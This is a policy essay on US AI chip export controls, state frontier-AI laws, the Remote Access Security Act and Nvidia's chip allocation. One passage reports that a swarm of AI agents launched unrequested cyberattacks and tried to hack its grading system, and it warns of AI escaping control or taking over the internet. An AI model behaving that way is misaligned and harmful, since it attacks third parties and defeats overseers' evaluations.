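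Heavier duties apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

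New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and requires them to register with the state. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, beginning in 2028.

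All three laws let developers decide how much compute to use. A company that publishes its framework and reports its incidents may train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 operations, on as many chips as it can get. SB 53 does not require it to publish how many chips it has or how much compute a model took. The only part of SB 53 that deals with acquiring chips is a plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, which would give university researchers and others more compute. Caps on compute, including the one in California's SB 27, are still proposals.

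The two thresholds also miss some developers with a lot of compute. A start-up can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on chips long before it has $500 million in revenue, and until then the heavier duties don't apply to it. As training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models also fall below the compute threshold. Even at the low end of the estimates given earlier, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. SB 53 partly provides for this by directing a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

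The Trump administration wants states to regulate AI less. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes an order of December 2025 meant to protect AI companies from the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, which would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge.

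### Renting chips in Virginia from China

A Chinese company may still rent advanced chips in an American data center. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump. The legal reason is the same as for the Texas buyer. The chips stay where they are, and BIS does not treat rental as an export. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) confirms that American export controls generally do not stop a data center from renting chips to customers, even when shipping the chips to them would require a licence.

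The November 2026 rule did not change this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it as a measure against arrangements "involving data centers in third countries". Some uncertainty remains over the clause that gives existing operators 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says the clause refers to data centers that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies, even if they receive no more chips. An American provider with sites abroad has reason to worry about the "future export restrictions" that BIS threatens, and might ask the agency about its own position.

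U.S. rules do restrict a Virginia provider based on the purpose of the work. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* for export controls extends the controls to "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located", and BIS uses this authority to stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons of mass destruction programmes and military intelligence services. A provider that knows it is training a model for Chinese military intelligence needs a licence, even if the chips never leave Virginia. It must also refuse customers whom the Treasury has put under blocking sanctions. These restrictions depend heavily on what the provider knows, and they would not normally cover a commercial developer in Shenzhen that wants to train a chatbot.

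BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, reproduced by the research database Agora, would have given American providers another reason for caution. It listed "red flags", signs that a company may be about to help someone break export law. One was a request for computing services to train a very advanced closed model for a company headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. Such a customer would probably want to send the finished weights home, and if it did so without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted the violation. BIS never enforced this, and in November 2026 it removed the classification for model weights on which the warning depended. This removed an obstacle to renting chips in the United States to Chinese developers, although the same rule made it harder to rent them chips in Malaysia.

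Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips Chinese companies rent in the United States. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that these companies could have remote access to computing power equal to 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's total advanced AI compute by about 60%. This implies China has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s from all other sources. IAPS does not say how much of the rented computing power is in American data centers and how much is abroad. If a large share is abroad, the November rule gives these companies a reason to move their work to the United States.

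### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed Representative Lawler's bill on rental, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would extend ECRA beyond exports, reexports and in-country transfers to cover remote access, so BIS could require licences for it and punish violations.

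The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under American jurisdiction from another location. This covers a company in Shenzhen that logs into a server in Virginia, but not an American company that logs in from Texas. The definition includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider might be liable if it carelessly failed to find out who was using its machines. Providers would then have a strong reason to check their customers' identities, which was much of the aim of the abandoned 2024 proposal.

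The bill would let BIS write regulations that name the restricted chips, countries and uses, but only where use of an item might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would forbid nothing until BIS issued those regulations, and an administration that wanted to avoid trade tension with China could leave the power unused.

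Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower version in December 2025. It would cover only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only the most basic kind of cloud service, in which the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software. IAPS objects that the same customer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the training software. It recommends that the Senate include such platforms.

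The Senate version may also miss some Chinese subsidiaries. IAPS summarises it as covering companies located or headquartered in one of the listed countries and persons subject to their jurisdiction. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary with its own head office in Kuala Lumpur would not obviously be covered. The existing export rules, by contrast, depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The House version would cover the Malaysian subsidiary because it applies to any foreign person. But it might miss a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, since export regulations do not generally treat a company incorporated in the United States as foreign.

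The broader House text appears to cover not only chips but also finished software used over the internet, including AI models. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls against military intelligence, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access to the models. IAPS doubts whether existing law clearly allows such a restriction when users only send questions to a model and never receive its weights. The House bill would remove that doubt by authorising such restrictions, and IAPS urges Congress to set careful limits if it grants this power.

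The Remote Access Security Act's prospects are uncertain. In July 2026 Freshfields gave it "a meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. That same month, lawmakers moved to add three other export control measures to the defense bill, but not this one (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

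### One cluster, four deals

Four possible deals, each for a cluster of 20,000 B200s with a combined TPP of 720 million, illustrate the differences. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 64 days.

| Deal | Licence needed in December 2026? | Likely result | Effect of the House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in Shenzhen, buying the chips for China | Yes, because the chips would go to China | Refusal, because the B200 is too powerful for case-by-case review | None |
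| Its Malaysian subsidiary, buying the chips for Malaysia | Yes, because of its Chinese parent and because Malaysia is one of the five added countries | Refusal, because BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad | None |
| The same subsidiary, renting the chips in Virginia | No, unless the provider knows of a forbidden use or user | The rental goes ahead | BIS could require a licence |
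| An American company, buying the chips for Texas | No | The sale goes ahead | None |

If the customers wanted H200s instead, only the first result would change. BIS would review the Shenzhen company's application case by case, and the company might get its chips. If the subsidiary tried to rent the B200s in Malaysia from a Singaporean owner, the November rule would require a licence to supply the data center, because the cluster would be 60 times the threshold size.

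The American company in Texas might have duties under the state laws if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and offered it to the public in California, New York or Illinois, but those duties would not require it to give up any chips.

The Chinese subsidiary in Virginia gets the same 64-day training run as the company in Texas. It does not own the chips, and its provider can cut it off at any time, perhaps at Washington's request. But once the run is finished, the subsidiary keeps the model even if it loses access to the chips. If the weights total about one terabyte, it can send them to Shenzhen over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

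## Why do the controls stop at the border?

The American government treats AI chips as a source of national power, which it wants to limit in China and build up at home. Defenders of this policy add that American companies are subject to American law, so the government has other ways to deal with them, and that limits at home would cost Americans a great deal. These arguments are strongest if the danger is what the Chinese state might do with AI, and much weaker if the danger is that somebody, anywhere, builds a system nobody can control.

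### Chips and military power

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its first AI chip controls in October 2022 on national security grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, commit human rights abuses, and develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. An accelerator used for these purposes can equally run commercial software such as a shopping app, and the seller cannot tell from an order how it will be used.

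The stronger argument for the controls is that they limit the total number of chips in China. No export control could keep every chip from the Chinese army, which would need only a few to run a finished model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. He said the controls could stop a Chinese company from getting a million chips, a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars, but were never really meant to stop one from getting tens of thousands, some of them smuggled. He compared the systems that AI companies are trying to build to a new country of ten million people, all as able as Nobel laureates, who could analyse intelligence or steer swarms of drones. If that comparison is right, the country with more chips would have more of these workers.

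The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned similarly in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales to China. It wrote that it wanted to maintain American "technological superiority" and to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap on China's share of each chip fits that aim, but would make little sense if BIS considered even one H200 in China unacceptable.

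The government has begun to apply the military argument to finished models too, as in the Commerce Secretary's 2026 letter to Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that BIS can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm describes applying export controls to an AI model as novel.

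The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the military rationale, arguing that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the army, and that no military-linked Chinese firm would send sensitive data to a rented data center abroad. The second argument is persuasive for secret data, but a civilian company could train a general-purpose model on rented chips and later give the army the weights. The companies' civilian business today is also weak evidence of what the Chinese state could demand of them in a war.

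Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States needs AI to defend itself but asks how a better model would lead to military domination, since drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as AI. He also asks whether an advantage works outside benchmarks, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release. These are factual questions, although much of the evidence is probably secret.

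### Companies within reach of American law

One explanation is that export controls make up for the legal authority the United States lacks abroad. American developers "can all be brought under the same law", as Amodei put it in the ChinaTalk interview, but no authority stands above the United States and China. A court can order an American company to hand over documents, people it harms can sue it, prosecutors can charge its executives, and Congress can tighten the rules if it proves careless. Washington has hardly any of these powers over a developer in Shenzhen, so it has to act when somebody sells the chip.

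This is a good reason to have fewer limits at home, but not to have almost none. A government that can regulate a company may still choose not to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, and the leaders of six large companies signed a voluntary accord on AI (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Lawsuits cannot replace rules if the feared harm is a catastrophe, because a court can award damages only after the harm is done and a bankrupt company cannot pay them.

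The argument from jurisdiction explains some oddities in the rules better than the military argument does. Morrison Foerster describes an exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries, which favours companies that American courts can reach. The same argument applies to Chinese companies that rent chips in Virginia, because Washington can reach their provider. For that reason, Amodei was less worried about these rentals than about sales, but he wanted the government to stop large-scale rentals eventually.

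### What limits at home would cost

American businesses, hospitals and laboratories use services that run on these chips, and a strict domestic limit would make those services scarcer or slow their improvement. Amodei (2026) predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If his prediction is even partly right, people would die because of a delay, which is a stronger argument against domestic limits than lost profits.

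The controls on China cost Americans less. If Nvidia's licensed sales to China continued at the pace of the quarter it reported in November 2026, they would make up roughly 4% of its annual revenue. That figure understates the loss, because American restrictions and Chinese discouragement had already reduced those sales. The Cairo Review puts the total cost to chip designers, memory makers, toolmakers and their suppliers in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also counts China's retaliatory bans on exports of critical minerals, which hurt manufacturers of electric cars and other goods.

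Most of the remaining loss falls on people in China, who miss out on some of the same medical and scientific benefits. Few people would object to a government putting its own citizens first to some degree, but how far it may do so is a question of values that no estimate of the losses can settle. How much people in the United States would lose from a domestic limit depends on what it covers. A cap on R&D compute alone would leave existing services running.

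### Encryption, supercomputers and uranium

The United States has restricted exports of a technology before while leaving it unrestricted at home. For most of the 1990s, Americans could use encryption of any strength, but software for general export could usually have keys of no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, so a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. Netscape released a version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and a version with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher decrypted a message protected by the weak version in about eight days, using spare time on computers at research institutes.

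The limits on encryption exports targeted foreign buyers because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. The policy failed mainly because anyone can copy software. In 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan back into a computer. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000. Some officials had wanted to extend them to Americans instead. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill that would have required domestic encryption products to include a way for police to read encrypted data, but Congress never passed it.

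The supercomputer controls of the same decade look much more like today's chip rules. The Commerce Department rated computers by their theoretical operations per second and, from 1995, sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to China needed a licence above 2,000 million operations per second for military users and 7,000 million for civilian ones. American universities and companies could buy computers of any speed. Officials feared that other countries would use the machines to design nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers soon reached the thresholds, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as too powerful to export freely. By 2002 the government had raised the limit for countries such as China to 190,000 million operations per second.

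The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) at home and abroad. It made the government the owner of all such material in the United States, through a new civilian commission, and banned private exports. It also cut off nuclear information to other countries, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Congress let private companies operate reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964, but they still need a licence to possess it.

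| | Encryption, 1990s | Supercomputers, 1990s | Fissile material, from 1946 | AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it almost for free? | Yes | No | No | No, but they can copy models trained on it |
| Ordinary civilian uses | Many | Some, mostly in research and engineering | Very few at first | Many |
| Main owners in the United States | Companies and the public | Government, universities and companies | Government at first | Companies |
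| Main fear | Foreigners hiding messages | Foreign weapons | Bombs in anyone's hands | Foreign weapons, misuse and loss of control |
| Limits at home | None | None | State ownership, then licensing | Almost none |

AI chips most resemble supercomputers, because both are commercial machines with a performance rating that soon goes out of date. Like fissile material, they are also physical, countable and made by very few producers, so a government could control them at home if it chose to. But in 1946 the US government had made nearly all the fissile material itself and had hardly any private industry to take over, whereas private companies already design, sell and own most AI chips. And because a single chip is harmless, while a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, a domestic system modelled on the 1946 Act would make sense only for large clusters.

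These differences affect how the government might control chips at home, but whether it should depends on what it fears. Export controls are appropriate if the fear is a foreign weapons programme, as with supercomputers. If the technology would be dangerous in anyone's hands, as plutonium is, the controls should apply to everyone.

### A dangerous system built in America

If an AI system escapes its developer's control, it makes little difference whether the developer is American or Chinese. The same is true if a terrorist uses a model to build a biological weapon. Export controls do nothing about either danger when the model comes from an American company with unrestricted access to chips.

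In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He reports less severe incidents at other developers, including Anthropic. His forecast may be too alarming, but the OpenAI incident shows that American ownership does not keep an AI system under control.

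One reply is that American developers are more careful. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run risks that "US companies are carefully preventing". This is hard to reconcile with his own account of incidents across the American industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues more convincingly that the danger depends on the safeguards a developer chooses and the society that governs it. That would justify judging each developer by its safeguards, to which nationality is at best a rough guide.

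How much the controls reduce the risk of an accident depends on how carefully Chinese developers work compared with American ones. Suppose there are five American frontier developers and one Chinese one, the upper end of Amodei's count in early 2025, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98^6, or 11.4%. If export controls stopped the Chinese developer completely, the chance would fall only to 9.6%. If the Chinese developer were five times as dangerous as each of the others, the chance would be 18.6%, and stopping that developer would remove almost half of it. The percentages are invented, but they show why the two sides need to establish how carefully Chinese companies work. The Cairo Review notes that some Chinese models lacked the guardrails against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic considers important,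 although Anthropic had apparently tested DeepSeek's models and found no serious danger.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet he assumes that the same systems will obey the government in China. If nobody can control them, China gains nothing by building them first. But someone who doesn't know whether such systems will be controllable can reasonably worry about both outcomes and should want protection against both. Amodei wants both protections, and in November 2026 he proposed speed limits for American developers while asking the government to keep its export controls. The objection from nationality is therefore a strong argument against relying on export controls alone, but it gives no reason to abolish them.

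### Do the controls speed up a race?

If Chinese leaders believe that the United States means to stay ahead for good, they have a reason to hurry and skip safety work. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing could act against Taiwan or attack American interests if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. A large American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. The Cairo Review adds that either country might consider attacking the other's data centers, by hacking or by force.

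Rivalry with China also weakens the case for limits at home. Opponents of AI legislation argue that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct" in 2025. Trump played down calls to slow AI development in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

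In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said the two countries would race anyway because AI is so valuable economically and militarily. He thought the race would be most dangerous if they were evenly matched, since neither could pause without falling behind. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but only holding the rival back gives it more time to be careful. He suggested that with a two-year lead, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe. This works only if the lead is long enough and the companies use it to work on safety.

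The evidence so far does not show how Beijing will respond. Amodei recalled that China had shown little interest in earlier American approaches on AI safety, but the chip controls were already in force by then, so nobody can say how China would have responded without them. In September 2026, with the controls still in place, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the controls evidently do not prevent all cooperation. By early October, however, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

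*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) gives some evidence of how the rivalry affects Chinese researchers. Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would keep developing their models whatever he did, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Zhang found overwhelming support for the post on Chinese technology forums, though one engineer's post cannot show how the Chinese government makes decisions. Liu was writing about competition between companies and about American developers, and chip controls are only one source of such feelings.

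Better evidence could show whether the controls make Beijing hurry or make war more likely, but people who agreed on every probability might still disagree about how much extra risk of war is worth accepting to keep an authoritarian government from taking the lead in AI.

### Security or pretext?

The Chinese government says that national security is an excuse for the controls. In June 2026, a few days after BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries, the commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). After the November rule on remote access, a foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened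 countermeasures and said the rule departed from a consensus between the two countries' leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction would stand even if the American fears were sincere. When a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, nobody in the deal is American, yet the data center may need an American licence to get the chips. Washington claims jurisdiction because the chips contain American technology. The dispute is over sovereignty, and facts about AI cannot resolve whether the United States is entitled to regulate trade between other countries on that basis.

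Chinese analysts focus on the motives behind calls for controls. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The state-backed Global Times replied that the essay's real aim was to curb Chinese AI and called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes several critics. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory for Amodei to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once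 worked with Amodei, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations, and that this raises its valuation.

American policy gives these critics some support. BIS names technological superiority as an aim, and Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China under an arrangement that includes a 25% tariff. A government that thought the chips were too dangerous to sell would not normally allow the sales in return for revenue. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, says Washington repeatedly eases the controls for a while and then revokes the licences. He says Chinese companies can respond by using domestic chips where these are good enough.

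Commercial advantage doesn't explain other parts of the policy well. The controls cost Nvidia and AMD sales, and Nvidia has argued that the controls send customers to Huawei. American AI developers do benefit when their Chinese competitors lack chips, but Amodei also wants limits on his own industry. A cynic could answer that established companies often welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts focus so closely on American balance sheets and polls that they underestimate how sincerely many Americans believe authoritarian AI is dangerous.

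The controls deliberately hold back a competitor, though their security purpose can still be sincere. If computing power strengthens both a country's military and its economy, the United States cannot restrict one without restricting the other. Officials in Washington consider the economic harm acceptable as a way to limit China's military power. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the controls unjustified suppression of the country's high-tech industries, and would presumably still do so even if it accepted that the American fears were real.

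## Who decides today which American buyers get chips?

Private companies decide which American buyers get chips. A buyer needs no permission from the federal government, but it needs a chip designer to accept its order, factories with capacity to make the chips, money to pay for them, and a building with enough electricity to run them. Companies that can't manage all of this rent chips from one that can, usually a large cloud company. Governments affect the outcome mostly through electricity and planning rules that aren't specific to chips, and their own programmes for researchers are small by comparison.

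A young AI company without a data center would need at least $600 million to buy the chips alone for a deal like the one for 20,000 B200s in Texas, from the comparison of four deals. Fortune (2026) puts the price of an Nvidia AI chip at over $30,000.

### Joining Nvidia's queue

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, explained how the company handles such orders in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The buyer first gives Nvidia a forecast of its needs, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. The forecast secures nothing until the buyer places a purchase order. Nvidia then serves customers first in, first out, but it may move someone else ahead if the buyer's data center isn't ready. Huang said Nvidia never gives chips to the highest bidder and keeps to its quoted price even if "demand goes through the roof". On an earnings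 call two years earlier, reported by Fortune (2024), he had said only that "we allocate fairly".

Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. In August 2026 it forecast that its revenue would grow 70% in the next fiscal year but said demand was growing at 100% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). At those rates, if Nvidia could fill every order this year and kept its prices the same, it could fill about 85% of orders next year. It has since raised the forecast, but it was already unable to fill every order. Even Nvidia's own research teams were short of GPUs in April, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described dividing up GPUs inside his company as "pain and suffering".

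Rental prices also rose. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that renting an H100 for a year cost about $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and about $2.35 in March 2026. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper with age, so a price rise for a chip released in 2022 suggests that customers could not get as many newer chips as they wanted.

A fixed price at least keeps a small buyer from being outbid while it waits. But the readiness test favours companies that already have powered buildings, especially several of them. If one of Amazon's sites runs late, Amazon can take delivery at another, whereas the young company in Texas has only one site and may lose its turn. Nick Patience, an analyst who attended an Nvidia conference in Berlin in October 2026, reports Huang's view that when a site is delayed, the compute is shipped somewhere else. That could be another country. AI Frontiers' *Exporting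 Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that American companies compete with foreign buyers for the same chips.

All of this is company practice, and Nvidia can change it. Huang resigned in November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company while the board looks for a successor. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

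### Factory capacity

Nvidia can promise chips only if its suppliers have promised it capacity, and it has been reserving that capacity. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026) to $279 billion by August 2026, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Nvidia's total cost of revenue was $24 billion in the quarter to July, so at that rate the August commitments would cover almost three years of production, or less if output keeps growing. In November Shilov put the figure at $390 billion, or $540 billion including commitments to customers.

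Some of the reserved capacity does not exist yet. In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement under which the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand its production of substrates for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. A substrate is the layer that connects a packaged chip to its circuit board. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity, which Kinsus will dedicate to Nvidia, is due in the third quarter of 2028.

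TSMC is Nvidia's most important supplier, but Huang told Patel that the two companies have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract, relying on trust and "rough justice". Without having to go through any public process, TSMC decides how to divide its advanced packaging among Nvidia, Google's chip partners, Amazon and AMD, and the three big memory makers make similar decisions about high-bandwidth memory.

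These reservations make it hard for a customer that one designer turns away to buy from another, because the big American designers already take nearly all the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia turned the Texas company away, AMD could sell it more chips only by diverting them from another customer or by getting more capacity from the same few suppliers. The reservations are defensible because suppliers would be reluctant to build factories without guaranteed orders, but they mean that decisions made in 2026 will largely determine who can sell chips in 2028.

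### Who pays

Few young companies have $600 million, so the Texas buyer needs investors or a loan. Lenders can take the chips as security, but chips lose value quickly, so lenders also want signed contracts from customers who will pay to use the chips. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, borrowed $7.5 billion on roughly this basis in 2024 from a group led by Blackstone and Magnetar. A start-up without signed customers will struggle to get such a loan, even if it is near the front of Nvidia's queue.

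Nvidia is itself one of the largest sources of money. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025 (Nvidia, 2026). Patel mentions reports that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. According to Peddie, it had also committed $29 billion to cloud agreements and offered credit support for AI infrastructure, including up to $105 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Credit support lowers the lender's risk because Nvidia takes on some of the loss if the borrower cannot pay.

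Customers with strong credit also get more time to pay. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion in January 2026 to $63.1 billion in July, which Hudson Labs attributes to longer payment terms on large deals with certain investment-grade customers. The young company in Texas would not have an investment-grade rating, so it would probably have to pay sooner than its larger competitors.

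Investment can also determine whose chips a company uses. Huang said that Google and Amazon made huge early investments in Anthropic, which used their compute in return. Nvidia was not then in a position to do the same. He said his mistake was not understanding that AI developers needed so much money from their suppliers, and that he would not repeat it.

### Does Nvidia favour or punish customers?

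Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia divides up scarce chips to keep smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda in business. Huang rejected this, saying Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners. But he also said that without Nvidia's support, CoreWeave would not exist, and Nscale and Nebius, two other young cloud companies, would not be where they are today. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and promised it up to $6.3 billion of further backing.

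Both of Huang's statements could be true. If Nvidia gives a company the money to place a large order early, it can treat that order like any other and the company will still get chips it could not otherwise have bought. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, thinks this is deliberate. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* summarizes his argument as Huang "bankrolling neoclouds to engineer a multipolar world". Nvidia has a reason to want one, since its largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design competing chips.

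The evidence that Nvidia punishes buyers for dealing with its competitors is weaker. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip start-up Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that customers were afraid Nvidia would delay their orders if it found out they were talking to a competitor. Ross was himself a competitor, and he was repeating what unnamed customers had told him. News reports later that year said the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit.

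That investigation has not ended. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, describes a "years-long" antitrust inquiry into Nvidia's broader practices that was still going on in late October 2026. The department has added questions about two deals:

- In 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $17 billion, the value given by Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, and hired Ross. Investigators want to know whether Nvidia structured the deal as a licence to avoid antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.
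- In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and test AI models, for almost $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says that officials are asking how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors.

Nvidia has not cut off some well-known customers that also use its rivals' chips. Anthropic runs mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips, yet Nvidia invested in it, and OpenAI remained one of Nvidia's main customers after agreeing to buy from AMD. But these companies are too valuable for Nvidia to offend. A small buyer has much less bargaining power and could not easily tell a punishment from an ordinary delay. Records of when customers ordered and received their chips would show whether Nvidia really serves them in order. Investigators can demand those records, but Nvidia does not publish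 them.

Even if an antitrust case against Nvidia succeeded, the company would probably still decide which buyers get its chips and when. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, although a dominant company may not use that choice to shut out competitors. A court could therefore forbid Nvidia from punishing customers who buy elsewhere, while leaving it free to decide the order in which it fills orders.

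### Electricity and permission to build

Buyers also need a data center with enough power to run the chips. Each B200 draws up to about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips. The Texas cluster would therefore need about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use.

The local utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the buyer may wait years for new equipment. States have begun to set terms for these connections, partly because some developers ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay for the study, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere, and accept being disconnected in a grid emergency. That law would not cover the 40-megawatt cluster, but a tariff in central Ohio would.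 Since July 2025, it has required new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. The company does not yet know when its chips will arrive, and it would have to pay for at least 34 megawatts even if they were late.

A rich company can sometimes avoid the wait for grid power. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines next to its data center in Memphis because the grid could not supply enough power quickly. Neighbours and environmental groups objected to the pollution.

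Local governments can also refuse to allow data centers. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, used to approve them automatically in many areas. Since March 2025, its elected board has had to vote on each one. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year after residents protested a proposed project.

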